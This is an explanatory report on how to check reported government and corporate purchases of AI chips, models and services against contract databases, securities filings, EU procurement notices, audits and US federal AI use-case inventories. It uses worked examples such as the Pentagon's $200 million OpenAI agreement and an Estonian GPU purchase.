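# Checking reported purchases of AI compute, data and services against public records

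## What exactly is claimed when someone reports an AI purchase?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, buy specialised chips by the hundred thousand, and governments pay for access to finished models for their ministries and armed forces. Both report some of these purchases in press releases, contract notices, budget papers and filings for investors. Researchers who forecast AI progress rely on those reports because almost nobody outside the companies can go into the data centres and count the equipment. But a reported purchase can be anything from a minister's promise to a machine that has been running for a year.

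Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, measured in chips, electrical power or money. Data means the text, images, recordings and human judgements that developers train models on. Services are whatever a supplier runs for the buyer, such as cloud software or access to a model over the internet. Compute and services overlap, because many developers rent their chips. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

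When one company rents chips from another, the same chips can appear in both companies' reported purchases. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by its rival xAI. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the same total computing speed as about 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Adding xAI's purchases to Anthropic's counts those chips twice.

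The amount of compute a single buyer has may be disclosed in one unit and estimated in another. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the chips' published specifications and a guess at which chips OpenAI had. Epoch got a broadly similar answer by dividing OpenAI's press-reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute that year by plausible hourly prices. The chip figure is Epoch's inference from OpenAI's claim about power, but the two figures are often repeated as if they had the same standing.

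Governments and developers also report purchases for different reasons. US law makes federal agencies publish most of their contract awards, and politicians like to be seen acting on AI, but armed forces keep some purchases quiet. Private developers have to publish very little. They release information mostly for investors, customers and competitors, and they usually gain by looking well supplied.

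### Six stages of one purchase

Honest figures for the same purchase can differ widely. In an invented example, a health ministry that wants chips to read medical scans decides to rent them from a firm called Northgate Cloud at $2,500 per chip per month.

The minister tells parliament about a "$500 million AI computing programme". This *announced* figure includes a second phase for which the ministry has not yet invited bids. The ministry then signs a five-year contract with Northgate that lets the ministry order up to $300 million of capacity, enough for 2,000 chips for the full term. This is the *contracted* figure. The ministry's first binding order covers the 2,000 chips for one year, so the *committed* figure is $60 million.

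Northgate switches the chips on three months late, so by the end of the contract's ninth month it has *delivered* six months of capacity, worth $30 million. The ministry pays its bills two months in arrears, so it has *paid* $20 million. Its staff have used the chips for only 60% of the available hours, so the capacity *used* is worth $18 million.

On that day, a press officer could truthfully give any of six figures, the largest almost 28 times the smallest. Gaps this wide occur in practice. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic had signed for roughly $800 billion of chip capacity, on top of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

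The stages do not always come in this order. A buyer who puts down a deposit pays before anything arrives, and a buyer who must pay for a minimum amount may pay for chips that sit idle. The committed sum can also change, doubling if the ministry renews for a second year or falling if it cancels part of an order. Checking a purchase figure therefore requires knowing its stage and date.

### What a buyer may spend and what it must

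The $300 million in the example is a contract ceiling, which is the most the buyer may spend under the contract. The buyer can spend less. Ceilings make good headlines because they are the largest figure in the signed documents.

In US federal accounts, money the government has legally bound itself to pay is called an obligation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, gives the standard definition: "a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government" (GAO, 2005). Payment may follow at once or years later, so an obligation proves that the government has committed the money, but not that any later stage has happened. Money that has left the Treasury is called an outlay.

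A contract's reported value can be much larger than the amount the buyer has committed. In June 2025, the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI for prototype AI tools "with a value of $200,000,000", but obligated only $1,999,998, about 1% of that value, in the same notice. The department might or might not obligate the other $198 million later.

Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) uses the more careful wording "up to $200 million" and warns that many of the Pentagon's large computing contracts guarantee only a small percentage of the headline sum. The rest is in options, which are extra purchases the department can choose whether to make. Breaking Defense thought the OpenAI award compared well with those contracts because the work was due to finish by July 2026 rather than over a decade. The short schedule does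 make it more likely that the department would spend the full sum, but on the day of the award it had committed to only 1% of it.

Anyone who looks up such a contract in federal data has to pick the right column. *Amount of Award, Federal Action Obligation, Non-Federal Funding Amount* (2015), a page of the data standard from the White House budget office (OMB) and the Treasury, has separate entries for an award's obligated amount, current total value and potential total value. The potential value assumes that the agency takes up every option. A $10 million contract with three unused options of $1 million each has a potential value of $13 million, so adding up that column gives the most the contracts could be worth if agencies took up every option.

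Companies have a looser counterpart, the purchase commitment, which is a contractual promise to buy in future that the company may or may not be able to cancel. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. The commitment is firm, though most of the delivery and payment is still to come.

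### Why forecasters need the stages

Forecasters use purchase figures to estimate training compute, the total number of calculations used to make a model, because growth in compute has driven much of AI's progress. They convert money into chips and chips into calculations per second, then multiply by the length of a training run. Only chips that are running contribute to that total. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six. A forecaster who treated all chips sold as running would have overstated the world's capacity by between 25% and 67%. If capacity grows steadily by a factor of *g* each year and purchases are recorded *L* years before delivery, capacity is overstated by a factor of *g* to the power *L*. Epoch estimates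 that capacity grew about threefold in 2025. At that rate, recording purchases three months early overstates capacity by a factor of about 1.3, and counting a commitment as a delivery one year early overstates it by a factor of about three. In the second case, the forecast also dates the capacity, and any model that depends on it, a year too early. Installation times also change. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and as a matter of weeks by the end of that year.

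### Confirmed, contradicted or silent

A researcher checks a claim by comparing it with a document and reaches one of three verdicts. The document *confirms* the claim if it gives the same quantity, allowing for rounding, at the same stage and date. It *contradicts* the claim if the stage and date match but the quantities cannot both be right. In every other case, it is *inconclusive*.

By this standard, many apparent contradictions disappear. Suppose a newspaper obtains the health ministry's ledger and finds $20 million in payments after the minister announced $500 million. The ledger records payments, so it doesn't contradict the announcement. If he had said that the ministry had already *paid* $60 million, the ledger would contradict him.

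Public records most often neither confirm nor contradict a reported purchase, partly because most documents record one stage of a purchase, while most claims concern another stage or don't specify one. Secrecy is another reason. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contract awards to leading US AI companies. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) described the official announcements of that year's deals as "light on details". His news organisation, The Intercept, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages of paperwork on the contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many of those pages were heavily redacted. Companies also redact their own filings. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through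 2045*, Anthropic redacted the total of its compute commitments from its registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

Sometimes a search finds no record of a reported purchase. How much this should lower a reader's confidence depends on coverage, the share of all real purchases that the searched records contain. If coverage is *c*, and false claims leave no record, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the purchase is real by 1 − *c*. A reader who starts out 80% sure should drop to about 29% if the records cover nine purchases in ten, but only to about 76% if they cover two in ten. Coverage is rarely known precisely, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much weight to give a missing record.

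### When two reports are one

Independent confirmation is support from a source that did not get the figure from the party under scrutiny. News coverage often looks like independent confirmation when it is only repeating that party's figure.

Several reports of a purchase can rest on a single source. The Pentagon announced its $200 million contract with OpenAI on Monday 16 June 2025. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025) reported the figure in nearly the same sentence. Both credited the Pentagon, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* added no evidence and introduced two errors. It gave the completion date as July 2036 instead of July 2026, and it said OpenAI would receive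 $2 million immediately, when the notice had only obligated that sum, which is a commitment rather than a payment.

A second source is a useful check if it would reveal a mistake in the first. If the Pentagon had mistyped the value as $20 million, these articles would presumably have repeated the error.

The counterparty, or other side of the contract, is better placed because it holds its own records. OpenAI also wrote about the deal, which supports the contract's existence, but called it a "pilot program", which suggests something more modest than the headline sum. However, a seller launching a government business has as much reason as the buyer to favor a large contract value. The papers Biddle obtained came from the Pentagon, so they are not independent of it, but officials wrote them to run the contracts, not to impress the public. An ideal check would be independent of the buyer and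 written for a purpose other than publicity, and audited accounts from the seller come closest.

### The families of evidence

There are seven main kinds of evidence for AI purchases, which differ in the stage of a purchase they can prove and in who had a reason to skew the figures.

| Evidence | Stage it can prove | Who had a motive to shade it |
|---|---|---|
| Public contracts, including calls for bids and award notices | Contracted and committed; paid, where payments are public | The buying agency, towards a big headline or towards secrecy |
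| Official inventories, such as the list of AI uses that each US federal agency must publish | Used, but seldom how much | The agency, by leaving out awkward or sensitive uses |
| Securities filings | Committed and paid | The company, towards looking well supplied |
| Suppliers' accounts | Delivered and paid, usually without the buyer's name | The supplier, towards larger or earlier sales |
| Permits and satellite images | Delivered, for buildings and power but not for the chips inside | The site's owner, by asking for more power than it will need |
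| Court papers | Whichever stage the dispute turns on | The party that filed them |
| Leaks | Whichever stage the leaked page records | The leaker, by choosing the page |

Motive has to be weighed against the consequences of giving a false figure. Directors can face lawsuits over a misleading securities filing, whereas a minister who inflates a programme risks questions in parliament. False testimony can be punished too, but only for what the witness claims to know. When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, his testimony was good evidence of a plan but could not yet be evidence of the spending.

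Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic draws on several of these families, and they give different results. OpenAI reported its own capacity as 1.9 gigawatts. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts, around 70% as much, though OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor. Press accounts of the two firms' cloud bills put Anthropic's at just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025. Epoch found that ratio surprisingly low and suggested that Anthropic's spending may have climbed late in the year. If so, the memo and the bills could both be right, because the gigawatts describe capacity in December and the bills cover all twelve months.

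## What can public contract records show about government spending on AI?

A US federal agency making a large purchase usually starts by posting a call for bids on SAM.gov, a website run by the General Services Administration (GSA). Once the agency has picked a supplier, the official who signs the contract enters it in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), normally within three business days. Every later change, such as an order, an exercised option or a cancellation, needs its own entry. The Treasury's site USAspending.gov copies these entries and joins them to agencies' accounting data, so a reader can often follow a contract from signature to payment.

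Public contract records are incomplete because agencies don't have to enter most purchases below $15,000 ($10,000 until October 2025), and the public sees the Defense Department's entries only after 90 days.

An FPDS entry records the agency, the supplier, the dates, the type of competition, how the price was set, and the obligated, current and potential amounts. No field reliably marks a purchase as AI. The closest substitutes are two codes, one for the industry that does the work and one for the type of product or service. The industry codes come from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) and are far too broad to identify AI purchases. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that two of them, 54 and 51, held 98% of the AI spending it identified. Code 54 also covers lawyers, accountants and engineers, and code 51 covers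 publishers and broadcasters.

That leaves the description, a line or two of free text that an official types in, so most attempts to measure federal AI spending search descriptions for keywords.

### Counting contracts that mention AI

The longest-running series of such searches began in 2022 with *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The paper used contract data from the company Leadership Connect and included every contract from the previous five years whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It found 663 contracts, but only 556 had an industry code and 504 had a dollar value, so the money total left out almost a quarter of them.

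That total was over $1 billion for code 54 alone. Two years later, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) reported the same early batch as 472 contracts, with $261 million obligated and $355 million of potential value. That is 191 fewer contracts and roughly two-thirds less money, and the paper does not explain the difference. Some of the missing contracts may have been the ones without a dollar value, but removing those would not have lowered the total.

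The search probably also picked up contracts that had little to do with AI, because searching for the letters "AI" will catch any description that includes the name of a firm such as AI Solutions or AI Signal Research. AI Solutions had the most contracts in the first batch, and AI Signal Research had the second most. Larson and colleagues counted 69 for AI Solutions, about one in seven of the 472, including 56 with NASA and 10 with the Defense Department. In the newer batch, no supplier had more than four.

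The dollar totals grew quickly from one update to the next. Larson and colleagues reported $675 million in obligations and $4.56 billion in potential value. Denford and colleagues then found 1,743 new contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated and $91.8 billion in potential value, which they described as increases of 966% and 1,912%.

Those percentages compare batches that cover different lengths of time. The newest covers September 2023 to March 2026, about 30 months, so its obligations come to roughly $2.9 billion a year. The previous batch covers either 12 or 20 months. Larson and colleagues described it as the year to August 2023, while Denford and colleagues dated it from January 2022 to September 2023.

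The 2024 baseline has another problem. Larson and colleagues counted 657 Defense Department AI contracts, but their new batch held only 489 contracts from all agencies together, so the 657 must be a running total that includes the department's 254 earlier contracts. The newest count looks like a fresh batch, since NASA's contracts fell from 115 to 71, which would be unlikely in a running total. If the $675 million is also a running total, new obligations in the 2024 batch were only $414 million.

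Given these uncertainties, the yearly rate of obligations rose between fourfold ($675 million in 12 months) and twelvefold ($414 million in 20 months). The published increase, almost elevenfold, is within that range, but a figure less than half as large is also defensible.

### Potential value runs ahead of spending

Potential value has grown much faster than obligations. Agencies had obligated 74% of potential value in the early batch, 15% in the 2024 figures and 8% in the 2026 figures.

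New contracts always look like this to some extent, because agencies commit money year by year. But much of the change came from 251 new contracts on which agencies had not obligated any money. Larson and colleagues counted 226 with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. Together, the maximums add up to $4.14 billion, or 91% of all the potential value in that update. Larson and colleagues suggested that officials had set up these contracts at the largest value they had authority to sign, in case money became available later.

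Subtracting them leaves the other contracts with a combined potential value of $421 million, but agencies had obligated $675 million on those contracts. Obligations should not be able to exceed potential value, so some entries must have a blank or out-of-date maximum, and even the ceiling column can be too low.

Larson and colleagues interpreted the large-ceiling contracts as a shift "from experimentation to implementation". They may be right, but an agency can sign a contract with a $15 million maximum, place no orders and implement nothing. Two years later, Denford and colleagues concluded that the government was still experimenting, although they too treated the rise in potential value as a rise in spending. They reported that the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of federal AI spending, but that is its share of potential value. Its share of obligations could be quite different.

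Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* summarizes the same data and names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate contract value. These companies sell broad packages of software, research and staff. When a package's description mentions AI, a keyword search adds the whole contract to the AI total.

The wording of a contract's description can change the total. Suppose the Army signs a $100 million contract for logistics software, and $5 million of it pays for a module that predicts spare-part shortages with machine learning. The search would count the full $100 million if the official wrote "AI-enabled logistics" and nothing if the official wrote "logistics software", although the machine learning module accounts for $5 million.

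A search overstates AI spending when it includes contracts that didn't pay for AI, and understates it when it misses contracts that did. Let *N* be the amount a search finds, *p* the share of that amount that paid for AI, and *c* the share of all AI spending that the search finds. The real total is then *N* × *p* / *c*. If half of the $7.2 billion paid for AI and the search found 90% of AI spending, the real total would be $4 billion. If 80% paid for AI and the search found half of AI spending, it would be $11.5 billion. The researchers estimated neither *p* nor *c*. Hand-checking a random sample of contracts would be the obvious way to estimate *p*. Estimating *c* is harder because it requires finding AI purchases by some route other than the word "AI".

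### Why other counts give other totals

Firms that sell market research to government contractors publish their own totals. Deltek put federal AI contract spending at $5.6 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and Bloomberg Government put it at $8.4 billion over four years. GSA has given a much smaller figure, over $250 million a year.

| Count | Period | Total | Average per year | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
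| Larson and colleagues, early batch | About five years to 2022 | $261 million | About $50 million | Obligated |
| Larson and colleagues, 2024 update | 12 or 20 months to 2023 | $675 million | $405 million to $675 million | Obligated |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $2.9 billion | Obligated |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion | $36.7 billion | Ceiling |
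| Deltek | Fiscal years 2022 to 2024 | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion | Contract spending |
| Bloomberg Government | Four years | $8.4 billion | $2.1 billion | Contract spending |
| GSA | One year | Over $250 million | Over $250 million | Purchases |

The widest gap, between $91.8 billion and the other figures, exists because they measure different stages of spending. The $91.8 billion is the total of the contracts' ceilings, spread over however many years the contracts run. Dividing it by the 30 months in which agencies signed the contracts gives $36.7 billion a year, but that is not a forecast of annual spending.

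The Deltek and Bloomberg Government figures are close once converted to yearly rates. They are best compared with the Brookings obligations, because "contract spending" in federal data normally means obligations. Deltek's figure covers the three years from October 2021 to September 2024. If the $7.2 billion built up evenly, about $2.9 billion of it fell in the last of those years. Adding the full $675 million from the 2024 update gives about $3.6 billion, roughly $2 billion less than Deltek's figure. The real gap is probably wider, because spending was rising and less of the $7.2 billion would have come early.

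The remaining difference is most likely due to definitions. The Brookings researchers looked only at new contracts in each batch, whereas a count by fiscal year usually includes new money on old contracts. Market researchers also tend to search for related terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The Brookings search would miss contracts that use those terms unless the official also wrote "AI".

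GSA's figure is between a seventh and a twelfth of the other recent yearly averages. It is consistent with them only if it covers a narrow group, such as products their makers sell as AI, and leaves out research contracts and consultancy. Defence research alone would take the total well past $250 million.

These totals differ by a factor of ten or more, yet all of them could be correct. They are weak evidence of how much the federal government spends on AI, but better evidence of whether that spending is rising or falling, as long as the totals compared come from one series with a fixed method. Even the Brookings series doesn't keep its method entirely fixed.

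### What the records leave out

The most common omission is AI that an agency buys as part of another product or service. For example, an agency can use a language model through its existing cloud contract and pay by the amount of text the model processes, but the spending appears in FPDS as cloud computing. The same happens when a supplier adds an AI assistant to software the agency already licenses, which may raise the agency's bill but creates no new contract.

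Many software makers sell to the government through resellers such as Carahsoft, a Virginia firm that holds contracts on behalf of hundreds of them. The contract record then lists Carahsoft as the supplier, and the maker's name appears only if the official mentioned it in the description. Adding up the contracts under an AI company's own name will therefore miss whatever it sold through resellers, while including the reseller's contracts would also count everything else the reseller sells.

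Some military AI purchases, including OpenAI's Pentagon award, use other transaction agreements, a kind of contract that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules so that agencies can buy research and prototypes quickly. Agencies record these agreements in a separate part of FPDS, so people who download only the ordinary contracts miss them. Some agreements run through a consortium, a group of companies with one managing firm. The FPDS entry then names the managing firm, which passes the money to whichever member does the work. If a prototype succeeds, the agency can buy the finished system without a new competition, so there may be no further call for bids.

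Denford and colleagues published on 18 May 2026 and covered contracts up to March. Defense Department entries appear after a 90-day delay, so those from after 17 February would still have been hidden on the day of publication. The final weeks of their data are probably missing some defence contracts, unless Leadership Connect added them from the department's daily announcements of large awards. Even one missing contract could matter, because the department's contracts account for nearly all the potential value.

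Classified contracts do not appear in public records. Nobody outside the government can say how much AI spending they contain, and it can't be estimated from the unclassified total.

All these omissions lower the count, while keyword errors and ceilings raise it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. If a reported sale of AI to a US agency has no entry, that is weak evidence against the sale if it went through a reseller or a cloud contract. It is stronger evidence if the company claims a large direct contract with a civilian agency, signed months ago, because the databases cover such purchases well.

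### When the price says nothing about use

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with ceilings of $200 million each, matching the one OpenAI had received in June. The four companies had different products and histories with the government, so officials probably did not expect to buy exactly the same amount from each. The office seems to have chosen one round number for all of them. The four ceilings total $800 million, which is a poor estimate of what the Pentagon would spend, because it had obligated so little of OpenAI's ceiling at the start.

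One of the four agreements, Anthropic's, ran into trouble within a year. According to Denford and colleagues, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which they say effectively ended its work with the rest of the federal government too. A total of the ceilings announced in 2025 would still include $200 million for Anthropic.

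Civilian agencies were meanwhile getting models for almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would give each executive-branch agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, for $1. Anthropic offered Claude for $1, also to Congress and the courts. Google then offered Gemini at 47 cents per agency through 2026, and in September xAI offered Grok at 42 cents per agency until March 2027. Under the announced terms, OpenAI's year ended in August 2026, while Google's and xAI's offers are still open. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ended its offer early on.

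Denford and colleagues put the number of US federal agencies at 441. If all of them had taken OpenAI's offer, the government would have paid $441. Orders that small are far below the value at which agencies must report a purchase, so the databases might not include them. In the spending data, an agency where thousands of staff use a chatbot every day could look the same as one that had never opened an account.

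Low prices also distort growth rates. When an offer ends and an agency starts paying a commercial price, its recorded AI spending can jump from $1 to millions of dollars even if staff use the tools no more than before. A forecaster who mistook the jump for a surge in adoption would date the surge at least a year late. To find out whether staff use the tools, a researcher needs other records, such as agencies' AI use-case inventories, or counts of accounts and queries from the agency or the supplier.

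### One purchase followed through European records

AI purchases can be easier to check in small countries, because a single purchase is large enough for several offices to document. On 27 August 2025, the University of Tartu's High Performance Computing Centre in Estonia announced a plan to buy graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing (*Government boosts AI training capacity with a €3.2m procurement*, 2025). The university was buying them on behalf of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. The centre's head said its servers' computing capacity would grow tenfold by the end of the year.

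An EU database has an entry that looks like the same purchase. *Purchase of equipment to expand the capabilities of the GPU* (Publications Office of the EU, 2025) gives a final contract value of €1,940,998.80, about 39% below the announced figure.

Before explaining that difference, a researcher has to rule out that the announcement and the EU entry describe two separate purchases. The university is the buyer in both, and the EU entry also lists the ministry as a buyer. Both give seven parts and a deadline of 22 September, and the call for bids came out a week before the announcement. It is very unlikely that the university ran two GPU purchases for the same ministry, each in seven parts and with the same deadline.

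Tax is the easiest part of the gap to check. The EU value excludes value added tax (VAT), a sales tax. Estonia's standard VAT rate rose from 22% to 24% on 1 July 2025, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Value added tax*. Adding 24% to the EU value gives €2,406,838.51.

A third document, a July 2026 letter from the country's National Audit Office to the ministry about its 2025 accounts, supports this. Riigikontroll's *Märgukiri auditi „Riigi 2025. aasta raamatupidamise aastaaruande õigsus ja tehingute seaduslikkus“* (2026) puts the ministry's grant to the university at €2.4 million including VAT. The ministry told the auditors that this equalled what the university had paid for the equipment. The award and the audited grant agree to within rounding, and the documents come from offices with different roles.

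It is unclear from the announcement whether the €3.2 million included VAT. EU procurement law defines a contract's estimated value as excluding VAT. If the university followed that definition, VAT accounts for none of the gap, and the contract was 39% below the estimate. If the €3.2 million was a budget that included VAT, it should be compared with the contract value including VAT, €2.41 million. VAT then accounts for €466,000 of the original €1.26 million gap, leaving €793,000, a quarter of the announced amount, unexplained.

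One possibility is an unawarded lot. European buyers often split a purchase into lots that different suppliers can bid for, and a lot with no acceptable bid may not be awarded. The Estonian entry has seven lots but only a single total, so it does not show whether all seven were awarded. The full award notice should show this. TED, the EU's official notice site, has standard forms for reporting results, with fields for the winner and price of each lot and the number of bids. The university used one of these forms for TED's *Narva kolledžile teaduslabori robotite ostmine* (2026), which concerns laboratory robots.

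The other candidate is a cautious estimate followed by cheap bids. Buyers of GPUs sometimes pay much less than they planned. The Publications Office of the EU (2025) lists a physics research centre in Teruel, Spain, that estimated €257,000 for GPU servers and network equipment and paid €154,500, about 40% less, both without VAT. (That purchase had two lots, so an unsold lot could be behind it too.)

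In a Czech purchase listed in the database of the Publications Office of the EU, the price almost matched the estimate. The buyer estimated 21,821,000 koruna and signed for 21,820,000. This is probably because the buyer chose the winner by the total computing performance of the GPUs offered, so suppliers had good reason to use the whole budget and compete on how much hardware they could provide. A forecaster could use an estimate like this almost as if it were the price, whereas the Estonian and Spanish estimates would have considerably overstated the spending.

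The Estonian documents also cover the later stages of the purchase. Bidders had to promise delivery by 31 December 2025. The university awarded the contract on 15 December, and the parties signed the handover papers on 29 December, so the documents show delivery within two weeks of the award. The auditors did not confirm how many GPUs arrived or whether capacity had grown tenfold. The lots included log servers and network equipment as well as GPUs, so even the €1.94 million was not all for AI chips.

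A researcher who looked up the ministry's 2025 budget in November would have found a tenth of the announced sum and might reasonably have concluded that the government had exaggerated. The auditors found that the ministry had wrongly told them it had planned €3.2 million for the grant in that budget. The original budget line was €324,000, and the ministry raised it to €2.7 million on 30 December, the day after the handover. It did not sign the agreement authorising the university to buy on its behalf until 29 December, two weeks after the university had chosen the suppliers.

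The August announcement gives an estimate and the EU entry gives a contract value, so they describe different stages of the purchase and do not contradict each other. The EU entry confirms that the purchase went ahead. The audit letter contradicts the ministry's later claim about its budget, because both concern the same budget for the same year. Treating the announced figure as the price would give an error of 65% if the estimate excluded VAT and 33% if it included VAT.

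### What European notices add, and what they lack

A Brookings-style search would have missed the Estonian entry. Its title and description mention GPUs and scientific computing but not AI, although the announcement had "AI training capacity" in its headline. The entry's main product code was for network equipment. So European records have the same weakness as American ones, and a researcher finds more by searching for the hardware, buyer or supplier than for the word "AI".

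European notices are better than US ones for studying the period before a contract exists. They can include the buyer's estimate and the rule for picking the winner, as in the Czech case, and the technical specifications are often available. US agencies prepare estimates but rarely publish them. EU buyers must also publish many later changes to contracts. For instance, TED's *Procurement of hyper converged infrastructure with switches* (2026) reports that an Estonian foundation modified a contract for servers. The servers were for Georgia, so the buyer's address does not prove where the machines are.

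The value of a large European award can be hard to convert into an amount of compute. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys shared supercomputers, announced the result of its MIMER competition in May 2026. The contract in TED's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of MIMER Supercomputer* (2026) covers maintenance as well as the machine, so dividing its total value by the price of a chip would overestimate the number of chips.

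American databases show more than EU notices about what happens after a contract is signed. They record each new obligation and the amount left under the contract's ceiling, and USAspending often links payments to the contract. EU notices normally record nothing after the contract and its modifications. In Estonia, the evidence of payment came from auditors, who happened to look at this grant while checking a whole ministry. The American databases also include much smaller purchases, since EU-wide notices are compulsory only above a threshold of about €140,000 for central government supplies and more for most other public buyers.

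Britain goes further than either system by requiring public bodies to publish the text of most contracts worth more than £5 million, though they can black out sensitive passages. In the United States that text usually comes out only through a freedom of information request, and sometimes a lawsuit, as with the Pentagon's AI agreements. The British rule is part of the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Under the act, public bodies also post notices on a site called Find a Tender from early planning until a contract ends. British departments also publish monthly lists of payments over £25,000. The lists name the supplier but seldom the contract, so researchers still have to use the date and amount to match a payment to a cloud company or reseller with an AI purchase.

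## Do governments' own lists of AI uses match what they buy?

Contract databases rarely show whether an agency's staff use what it bought. US civilian agencies have to publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI, called an AI use-case inventory, which researchers can compare with the agency's contracts. The two match only loosely, because agencies leave tools off their lists and different rules apply to the lists and the contract databases.

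### What an inventory contains

The inventories began with Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, and Congress required them by law two years later. The order left out classified uses and research and development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the original instructions, which required each entry to give at least a name, a contact, a summary, the project's stage and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Agencies did not have to give a supplier, a price or a contract number, so an entry usually has no direct link to a purchase.

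The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories. According to Denford and colleagues' figures, the remaining agencies account for only about 1% of the potential value of federal AI contracts.

Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105% rise from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported a 69% rise, which implies about 2,130 uses for 2024. The lower 2024 count was probably taken before some agencies had sent in their lists.

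Even 69% overstates the growth in use. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to a NASA spokeswoman, the agency had started including research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide rise is about 51%. NASA had listed 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, so its count fell by 95% and then rose more than twentyfold, and at least the rise had little to do with how much AI it used.

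Each entry is a use of AI, not a purchase, though GovExec took the larger total as a sign of the government's "appetite to acquire" AI. In its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the US International Trade Commission, a small agency that investigates trade disputes, has separate lines for using Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an AI assistant, to sort email, draft documents and summarise meetings. Each line gives "1-100" licences or users. These are probably the same licences, so adding up the lines would count one purchase several times.

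An entry doesn't always mean the AI is in use, either. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest were still in preparation or already retired.

### What auditors found

GAO examined the large civilian agencies' inventories of AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Twenty of the 23 agencies had submitted one, and these contained 1,241 entries, 888 of them public. GAO compared each entry with the government's instructions for completing the inventories and found gaps or inaccuracies in 15 of the 20.

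Nine agencies had included 277 research projects that the instructions excluded, about 22% of all entries. The State Department later withdrew 15 entries because they weren't AI. Four agencies had duplicate entries. Agencies left the project's stage blank in 346 entries, and in another 151 they wrote something that wasn't one of the options, such as "FDA approved".

Most of these errors inflate the count. But GAO checked the lists against instructions, not against contracts or software, so it could find bad entries much more easily than missing ones. It could not show how many AI tools agencies had bought but left off their lists.

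GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity entries on the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses and found that one was not AI. The department did not check whether entries were labelled correctly.

The audit most relevant to purchases is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the inventory of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Auditors read documents and interviewed officials to look for missing entries. According to IRS officials, the agency had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases. None was in the internal inventory, which includes sensitive uses. GAO did not publish a count of the missing tools, so the share of IRS purchases missing from the inventory is unknown. More than a quarter of the inventory's 126 entries did not state the expected benefit.

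The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no list of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, and its first, in March 2026, had seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Officials told GAO that all seven were in early development. But in 2024 a senator had asked why the agency reported nothing after publicly acknowledging that it used AI to detect fraud in loan programmes, as ExecutiveGov notes. Unless staff had stopped using those tools by then, the new list is incomplete too.

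### What agencies have corrected

Agencies have been slow to correct their inventories. In a 2023 audit, GAO recommended that all 15 agencies with faulty inventories fix them, and its tracking page still listed all 15 recommendations as open. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had submitted newer inventories, but GAO found that these were also missing information. The page's latest notes date from August 2024, so it may not reflect later fixes.

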